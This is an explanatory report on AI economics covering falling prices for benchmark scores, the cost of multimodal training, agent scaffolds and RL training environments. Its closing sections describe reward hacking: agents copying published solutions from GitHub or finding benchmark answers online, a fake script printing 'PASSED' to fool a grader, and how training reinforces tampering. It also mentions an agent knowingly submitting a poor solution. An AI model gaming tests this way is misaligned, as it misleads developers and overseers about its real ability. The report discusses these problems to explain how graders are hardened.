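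METR's token counts for individual runs avoid this problem, which makes them better evidence than a chart of spending limits. At public token prices, successful attempts at tasks near a model's time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. Counting only successes makes agents look cheaper, since they tend to succeed at the less expensive tasks of any given length, but the share doesn't trend upward when failures are included either. This suggests that growth in time horizons has not depended on agents becoming more expensive relative to people.

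Agents can still become poor value on tasks with no natural end. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending beyond which people would achieve more for the same money. METR tested it on a speedrun, a contest to make a computing task run faster. Human contestants needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of improvement, worth about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record that people had already heavily optimised. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best model became worse value than people well before the spending limit. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain.

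### The falling price of a fixed score

To measure how fast a given score gets cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a constant score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

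| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 times |

The software result is based on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no fall. How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

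Epoch AI's later estimate is higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in science, mathematics and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, reaching that score took one of OpenAI's o3 models and cost 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

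The price in that example fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than average. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competitors reach it too. Waiting a year should therefore save a customer more on a new ability than on an old one.

Progress can also be uneven on a single test. In February 2026, Epoch AI compared two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only to about a third, equivalent to a roughly fivefold drop per year. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) describes a different pattern in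 Roodman's FrontierMath results, where the cost of reaching the chosen score hardly changed for a long time and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

The steepest recent fall in cost happened within one company, OpenAI. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and by the end of that month it had a cheaper model one point behind, at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of its cost per task. At a 13-fold yearly rate of decline, the cost would have fallen by only about 40% in those ten weeks. Most of the saving came from GPT-6.2 Sol's price per token, which is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

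### A much slower estimate

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a far smaller decline. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to capability scores for hundreds of models and estimated that, for a model of constant capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable methods give between 29% and 59% a year. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026, although the margin of error allows for a modest one.

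Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Epoch AI follows a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value and many customers would have abandoned. It also measures the price per token, so it misses savings from using fewer tokens. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose and all the savings came from shorter answers.

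Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen. But the token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and they came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The 13-fold figure still stands as an estimate for customers who shop around, but it doesn't measure the fall in a typical company's AI bill.

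### Why the same score gets cheaper

Smaller models catch up with larger ones. Developers can use distillation to transfer much of a frontier model's skill to a smaller model, which needs less computation per token.

Models also learn to reach an answer in fewer steps. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. This can make a model cheaper to use than one with a lower price per token, as results on FrontierMath show.

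Better serving software lets the same chip generate more text with the same model. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts four of them, the pass produces at least four tokens instead of one. Other methods save memory. A model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text as it writes, and compressing these results or packing them more tightly lets one chip serve more customers at once.

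New chips lower the cost further. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware for a given amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of about 1.4. To separate falling costs from the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and sell access to, so providers have little room for a markup. Prices for those models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a factor of a little over three for better methods, including distillation and better training data.

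The hardware factor may be too low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that performance in serving models can improve by much more than a chip's raw speed suggests, so some of the gains attributed to better methods could come from better chips. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that prices could also fall because investors are subsidizing them. Those subsidies would have to keep growing to explain a 13-fold fall every year, so they are more likely to distort individual prices than to cause the trend.

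### Benchmarks may flatter small models

All these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally good. Epoch AI doubts this for distilled models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work and to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks. It also suspects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it.

Artificial Analysis changed its main index in October 2026 so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models make up much of the cheap end of the market, so some of the apparent fall in prices may have come from familiarity with public tests. But the new tests also cover different skills, which could explain part of the wider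 gap.

Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the analysis it lowered the yearly rate of decline by 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, a large change compared with the main estimate of 0.51. Benchmarks with leaked questions may still rank models correctly while exaggerating how much better the new ones are.

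GPT-6.2 Sol is a small example of the problem. It matched GPT-6 Astra on the general index at 15% of the price, but it scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. GPT-6.1 Sol had already been two points behind GPT-6 Astra on that index in September. Most of the three-point drop came from a test of answering questions about code, where GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did. For customers who need those facts, GPT-6.2 Sol is not equivalent to GPT-6 Astra.

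Checking the output also costs money, and the checker's time doesn't become 13 times cheaper each year, so the total cost of finished work will fall more slowly than the cost of the model's answer.

### A task that costs $50,000 at first

Epoch AI imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If the price then falls by a factor of r each year, the cost after t years is $50,000 / rᵗ. The table uses Epoch AI's rough range for r, which is five to ten. The last column adds a hypothetical frontier, where the cost of the hardest newly possible task triples each year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

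| Years since the first success | Same task, 5 times cheaper a year | Same task, 10 times cheaper a year | Hardest new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $500 | $450,000 |
| 3 | $400 | $50 | $1,350,000 |

If a person would do the original job for $8,000, the AI becomes cheaper after about 14 months at the slower rate and after less than 10 months at the faster one. If the price fell by only 40% a year, as in Zhu's index, it would take more than three and a half years. How long this takes is uncertain, but at any of these rates the high price of a given task is temporary. Only a customer who always wants the newest ability would keep paying high prices.

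A high price for running a model is weak evidence that the model was hard to build. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost from $0.82 to $3.26 per task depending on the effort setting, even though the model was the same at every setting. The price also includes whatever margin the company can charge while it has no close rival. High running costs at the frontier are mainly evidence that an ability is expensive to use when it first becomes available.

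The later price falls also don't show that frontier models have become easy to build. If a cheap model learned from an expensive one, its low price depends on work someone else already paid for.

Running costs add to building costs through reinforcement learning, because the developer must run the model on every practice attempt. At the customer's price of $3.26 an attempt, 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would cost about $520,000, though the developer would pay less. At $50,000 an attempt, 16 attempts at a single task would cost $800,000. Gundlach and colleagues add that expensive tests slow research, because a team learns less often whether a change has helped. Abilities that need very long runs are therefore harder to train and more expensive to use until the cost of each run falls.

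## What images, audio and video add

Language models can also take in images, sound and video once these are converted into tokens. A picture or a minute of speech can use far more tokens than a written description of it, so a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data, costs more to train and run than one that handles only text.

### From pixels to tokens

The most common design joins a finished language model to an encoder, a separately trained network that turns pictures into numbers. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) traces an image through Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model of this kind. The encoder splits the image into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the text tokens as one sequence.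 Qwen's developers first trained the encoder to match images with captions. They then trained all three parts together on questions about images, and finally on long videos.

Running the encoder takes relatively little computation. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) counts training computation as 6 × (encoder parameters × image tokens + language-model parameters × all tokens). If the encoder has 0.4 billion parameters and the language model 8 billion, the encoder adds 5% to the computation for each image token and nothing for text. Most of the extra computation comes from passing the image tokens through the language model. Using two networks also adds engineering work, because each has its own settings and training data and they respond differently to scale.

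A native multimodal model learns from text and images together from the start, and may not need an encoder. Shukor and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch contains 588 numbers, for the red, green and blue in each of its 196 pixels. One layer turns those numbers into a vector as long as a text token's, and the main model has to learn everything else about vision during pretraining. The developer builds only one network but can't reuse an existing text model, and must find a mixture of text and images that works for both.

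A natively trained model can still use an encoder. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on text, images and video, but mostly used a ready-made encoder for the pictures. Their models can also generate images, which takes more compute than reading them because the model removes noise from each picture in 25 steps and has to run again for each step.

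### How many tokens a picture or a minute uses

A square image 224 pixels wide, split into 14-pixel patches, becomes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Doubling its width and height would quadruple that. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allowed at most 1,536 tokens per image. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would need just over 2,000, so their software would shrink it and lose some detail, which matters for agents that work by reading a screen.

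The table below counts audio at 40 tokens a second, the rate used in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026). It counts each video frame as a 256-token image. Tong and colleagues sampled one frame a second.

| One minute of | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Speech, written down (about 150 words) | about 200 |
| Speech, as audio | 2,400 |
| Silent video, one frame a second | 15,360 |
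| Silent video, 24 frames a second | 368,640 |

If OpenAI counted tokens this way, an hour of video at one frame a second would cost about $9 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens. In training, a token takes the same computation whether it represents text or part of an image, so adding one image token for every ten text tokens raises the computation by 10% for a model of a given size.

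### When kinds of data compete

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran an early broad study of models that learn from several kinds of data. They trained more than 250 models on seven kinds, including text, code, images, speech and written descriptions of molecules. They then asked whether one model trained on two kinds did better or worse than two separate models would. Their formula for the loss of a mixed model is

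L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − S + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two separate models, and S is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are the penalty from competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Once the penalty is smaller than S, the mixed model does better than the separate ones. For speech and text, they predicted this would happen at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data, and it did do better. Smaller models had more trouble, and one with 2.7 billion parameters made no progress on speech for about 15,000 training steps.

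Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, with up to 4 billion active parameters, on captioned images, web pages that mix pictures with text, and plain text. The average loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is the amount of training computation, so ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. This held with or without a separate image encoder, though the models without one trained faster and used less memory. The exponent for GPT-3, which learned only from text, was −0.048, so adding images didn't make returns diminish noticeably faster.

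The same paper also compares native training with starting from a text model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The native model caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on pages that mix text and images. That is still less than the text model's 2 trillion, so native training could be cheaper for a developer starting from nothing. A developer that already has a good text model would probably spend less by adding images to it.

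Researchers disagree about how much data models need for images. The table gives the exponent b in D ∝ C^b, where D is the best amount of training data for a given amount of computation, C. With ten times the computation, the best amount of data is 3.2 times as large if b is 0.5 and 4.3 times as large if b is 0.63.

| Study | Text | Image data |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, no encoder | 0.48 | 0.48 |
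| Tong and colleagues, ordinary model | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, expert sub-networks | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tong and colleagues calculate from their ordinary models that a model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much image data, relative to text, as one with 1 billion. That would be a new difficulty for frontier developers. But using expert sub-networks halved the gap between the two kinds of data, and the other studies found little or no gap. The estimates for text alone range from 0.35 to 0.59, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the kind of data.

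### The cost to text skill

Images could weaken a model's text skill by taking up parameters and training time. Khandelwal and colleagues measured this in 268 runs with text, images and audio. By their fitted law, adding 100 billion image tokens to a run with 1 trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens and reduces the model's effective capacity for text by about 4%. Making up for both losses with a slightly larger model and slightly more text, and training on the image tokens themselves, would take about 20% more computation than a text-only run. Audio had no reliable effect on text.

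Wu and colleagues estimated that much less extra computation was needed. When multimodal tokens equalled 10% of text tokens, matching the loss of a text-only model took 4.7% more computation in total. At 30%, it took 16.9% more. The estimates may differ partly because Khandelwal and colleagues' models learned to predict images as well as text, while Wu and colleagues' models predicted only text.

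The images themselves may do little harm to performance on text. In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on identical data, except that one model in each pair received blank padding in place of every image, which kept the captions and the length of each example the same. The models' losses on plain text differed by at most 0.13%, and their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were close. Tong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Adding video without captions slightly improved their model's predictions of web text, while adding captioned images made them slightly worse. They attribute the decline to the captions, which don't read like ordinary text.

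However, their mixed models trained on 520 billion text tokens plus 520 billion other tokens, while the text-only model trained on only the 520 billion text tokens. The mixed models therefore used twice as much computation to end up about equally good at text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, doubling the text instead would have removed about 22% of the loss due to limited data. In another comparison, at 10²¹ FLOP, mixed and text-only models had nearly the same perplexity on web text. If that budget includes the image tokens, adding images barely worsens performance on text at this scale.

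Adding images to a finished text model is riskier. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that when the team behind Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, introduced images, text performance dropped immediately and recovered only gradually. When Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text model on a mixture that was only one-fifth text, the text loss jumped and didn't settle. With four-fifths text, the loss behaved as predicted.

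A model trained on images, audio and video may lose some text skill, but developers can limit the loss by adjusting the mixture of training data. How much loss they accept depends on what they want the model to do. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' law, a developer who cares equally about text, images and audio, and can train on 15 trillion tokens, should leave more than a third of the available text unused.

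### A supplement to text?

Video could supply many more tokens for training. At one frame a second, about 330 million hours of video would provide as many tokens as the estimated 300 trillion in public human-written text. Tong and colleagues describe unlabelled video as largely untapped. But a video token may teach a model less than a text token, and neighbouring frames are often nearly identical.

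In Wu and colleagues' first study, mixed models needed 5% to 10% less text computation to reach a given text loss, and each unit of computation spent on multimodal data replaced roughly 0.37 to 0.5 units spent on plain text. In the follow-up, blanking out the pictures left the text loss unchanged, which suggests that the savings came from the words in the multimodal data. If so, the pictures did not reduce the amount of text needed.

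Training on images did add some skills. On text-only puzzles about mazes and maps, models that had trained on images beat those that hadn't, and the gap grew with model size. The blank-image experiment confirms that the pictures contributed. The gains were steadiest in locating objects, navigating and planning moves, and less consistent in geometry and physical common sense. The added skills carried over somewhat to closely related text tasks, but average scores on general text benchmarks stayed flat, so there is no sign of a broader gain in capability.

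Good multimodal data can run short too. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over the same images was worth 63% as much as fresh images, and a third pass only 23%. Earlier work found that text keeps most of its value for about four passes.

The data also has to come in the right combinations. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on images and recordings of digits. One task was to add the digit in the image to the digit in the recording and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible from either source alone. Adding unmatched images and recordings never helped. The network needed matched pairs, and at least about 2,900 different ones before it improved at all. These were tiny classifiers, so we can infer little about frontier models from that threshold. But the result suggests that even a large number of unlabelled pictures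 can't fully substitute for pictures with good descriptions.

### Whether developers turned to images because text had run out

The industry was already training models on images before reports came out in late 2024 that text pretraining was stalling, and the stall didn't last. Aghajanyan and colleagues published their study in January 2023, and Shukor and colleagues cite Google's original Gemini, from the same year, as a model trained on all its kinds of data from scratch. A shortage of text therefore doesn't explain why the industry first added images. Tong and colleagues do give it as one reason for training on images and video, arguing that good text is finite and nearly exhausted while the visual world offers an endless supply.

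A simpler explanation is that handling images is useful, since a lot of work involves charts, scanned documents and screens. A shortage of text may still be a reason to use more video now. Testing that would require knowing how much the companies spend on each kind of data, and why.

### What the companies disclose

Khandelwal and colleagues, who name Google's Gemini 3 among the natively multimodal frontier systems, say that developers keep the details of training such systems as trade secrets. Google has been more open about the design of a small model that runs on a laptop, which Lacombe and Martins (2026) describe in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* as unified and "encoder-free". It describes its larger systems mainly by what they can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* advertises a model that can "create anything from anything", starting with video, but this description doesn't include the cost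 of training.

Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures whether images and audio take up 5% of a frontier training run or half of it. OpenAI's published losses cover only program code, and Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 runs isn't broken down by kind of data.

The academic studies can't settle what happens at frontier scale, because none of their runs used much more than 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶. Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest that competition between kinds of data fades as models grow, which would make the small studies too pessimistic about frontier models. The growing advantage on spatial puzzles also hints that some benefits appear only in larger models. To find out, a developer would have to pay for a second frontier-scale run that differed from the first only in whether the training data included images.

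## What agent tooling adds

Even a model that can read screenshots needs separate software, called a scaffold, to take them, click buttons and save files. Training a model to act well takes much more work than writing a scaffold, which is fairly easy, because the developer needs thousands of realistic tasks that can be scored reliably.

### How an agent works through a task

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command, usually on an isolated virtual computer, and adds the output to the record. The model may then tick off an item on a to-do list or write a note for later. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer record, and the loop repeats until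 the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

The simplest scaffolds, such as ReAct, do little more than this. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a similar scaffold and allowed 50 messages per task. Its three tools let the model run shell commands, run Python code and edit files.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the record of earlier steps each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call processes 200,000 tokens, and all 100 calls together process about 10 million. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, the input costs about $100, before any discount for repeated text. Keeping only the latest 50,000 tokens would cut the total to 4.4 million.

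Models also have a maximum context, the amount of text they can read at once. When the context filled up, Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions. An agent may then no longer have a record of what it has already tried, which is one reason to keep notes. To save context, an agent can also hand part of the work to a subagent, a second copy of the model that starts without the earlier messages and returns only its findings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses subagents to search code and plan next steps.

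Some scaffolds use several copies of the model for every decision. In Triframe, which METR built, one copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. This can catch mistakes, but each action takes many model calls. In preliminary measurements by METR (2026), GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with plain ReAct.

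### A forecast that overrated scaffolds

In early 2025, a good scaffold could nearly double a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, one assuming little effort to draw out a model's skill (light elicitation) and the other assuming a lot (heavy elicitation). For both, they extended the trend in models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and converted the ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve.

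Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% with light elicitation and 87% with heavy elicitation. The light-elicitation forecast was much too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. The heavy-elicitation forecast was too high. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the public leaderboard, found that the best entries up to the end of 2025 had solved 79.2% of the tasks. The gap between light and heavy elicitation was therefore between two and three points, not the 33 that Pimpale and colleagues had expected.

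Models had probably learned to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do. The best scaffolds of early 2025 had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Reasoning models do these things with less prompting. Pimpale and colleagues had based their forecasts mostly on older models, and had warned that reasoning models could beat those forecasts.

Faulty problems may explain part of the shortfall at the top. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems it had checked, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If correct solutions failed on all 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. But the ten best entries together solved 449 problems, so few problems can have been strictly impossible.

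The survey also allows models to be compared in roughly the same scaffold. With mini-SWE-agent, the score rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Opus 4.5, a gain of 24 points from better models. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with a much richer scaffold added only 0.8 points to Opus 4.5's score. On this test, a newer model in a simple scaffold caught up with the best scaffold of early 2025 in less than a year.

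### The same model in different scaffolds

Several comparisons keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. Liu and colleagues used existing leaderboard entries that shared a model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold for some of these models, and the survey's figure for Opus 4.5.

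| Test | Model | Scaffolds compared | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 29.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 19.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 3 | 7.5 |
| GAIA, Level 2 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GAIA, Level 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

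The differences on SWE-bench Verified shrink partly because comparing more scaffolds tends to produce a wider range. Teams also put different amounts of effort into their leaderboard entries. One team entered the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and its results ranged from 198 to 314 of the 500 problems solved, a difference of 23 percentage points.

In a cleaner experiment by Dan and colleagues, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation between runs. However, every combination of model and scaffold solved at least 84% of the tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

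METR reached a similar result when it checked whether its simple scaffolds had led it to underestimate time horizons. It compared ReAct with Claude Code for Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe only 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

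The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial products, because people usually check in on them during a task. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Starace's results are the best evidence that scaffolds still matter for strong models. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus 4.7 gained more from a structured scaffold than the smaller Claude models did. The 28-point difference leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, so the tools may account for some of the difference. Starace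 turned off the models' reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that makes a model write a plan first may just restore some of the reasoning it would normally do.

An unsuitable scaffold can greatly reduce a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-5 scored 46% with a specialised coding scaffold and 12% with a general-purpose one. It also cites a test in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. For coding, a strong model seems to need a working scaffold but not an elaborate one. The choice of scaffold still matters on web tasks and other work with mixed tools, though the evidence is more limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found a 27-point difference on customer-service tasks, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15.

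### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average, but costs varied widely. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected that test alone to cost about $20,000.

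They also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning produced equal or lower accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra reasoning made no difference, since about half the scores would then fall or stay the same by chance. The extra reasoning was also modest. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting allowed just 4,096 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much longer reasoning that raised scores in other studies.

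An agent may also need less private reasoning because it can test its ideas. On three of the benchmarks, agents that used tools to check their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because agents check more on tasks they are already solving.

General-purpose scaffolds usually did worse than specialised ones. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in nine of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific papers. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. Two other agents, both for web tasks, cost $171 and $1,577, but their scores differed by only two points. They used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

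The logs show that some agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. One scaffold included actual test questions among its worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of the improvement from a new scaffold may therefore come from fixing faults in the old one.

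Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar model rankings were across scaffolds. The similarity was 0.85 on the test of reproducing papers but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

### Building a training environment

If models now do what scaffolds used to do, developers have had to train them to do it. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the simulated surroundings that respond to them. Each task adds a prompt and a grader that scores the model's attempt.

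In a copy of Airbnb's website, for instance, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The grader compares the model's answer with the right one. A copy like this can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one, such as fixing a bug in a particular version of a program, because setting up another environment takes little work.

AI companies outsource much of this work. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, copying websites takes a lot of routine programming, which can be slow for the companies to do themselves. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers provide AI-generated copies that are too buggy to be useful for training.

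An environment for office work needs realistic documents as well as software. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, describes a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms outline a case based on their own work. They fill in the emails and files with help from AI, and Mercor loads the documents into copies of office software. The lawyers then write questions and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain.

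To test a rubric, Mercor has the model attempt a task ten times and scores the attempts. People and AI systems then check whether the scores match the quality of the work. Foody says that even Claude Fable can't reliably write the rubric for its own mistakes, and might get half the criteria wrong. Mercor sells human expertise, so it has a reason to stress this, but the problem is real. A model that could reliably recognise its mistakes would need less outside grading.

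Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, so that some attempts succeed and others fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached around 70%. Tasks therefore become too easy to be useful as models improve.

### When the score is wrong

A set of coding tasks can contain many faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark, but training environments for coding also combine a virtual computer with automatic tests.

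Some tests rejected correct work. One task required the name "Sample" for an application in a folder called "Sample.app", but the instructions didn't tell the agent to drop ".app". Other tests accepted wrong work. The tests for one task checked only how the program handled errors, so a function that always returned "false" could pass.

Agents could also get a passing score without solving the task. One frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts program code, on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. When the team blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of them. The grader was also vulnerable because it originally ran on the same virtual computer as the agent. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", and the grader gave full marks. Their revised version blocks internet access while the agent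 works and tests its code on a clean machine.

Models learn to exploit faults like these during training, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. Fifteen are honest and fail, and one passes by tampering with the test. Only the cheating attempt scores above the average, so training makes tampering much more likely. The algorithm can't distinguish this pass from a genuine one. Harder tasks make the problem worse, because there is less chance that an honest attempt will also pass and be rewarded.

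Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Building a grader that a model can't cheat takes many rounds of testing, and developers have to update the tests as models find new exploits.

### What environments cost

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of the messaging application Slack at around $300,000. A developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use as for a product it shares with competitors.

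Most of the money pays for people. In Foody's example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. Checking the tasks adds to the cost. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours examining possible faults in 200 tasks, or about two hours per task, which would cost roughly $300 each at Foody's hourly rate. That doesn't include the automated audits that had found the possible faults.

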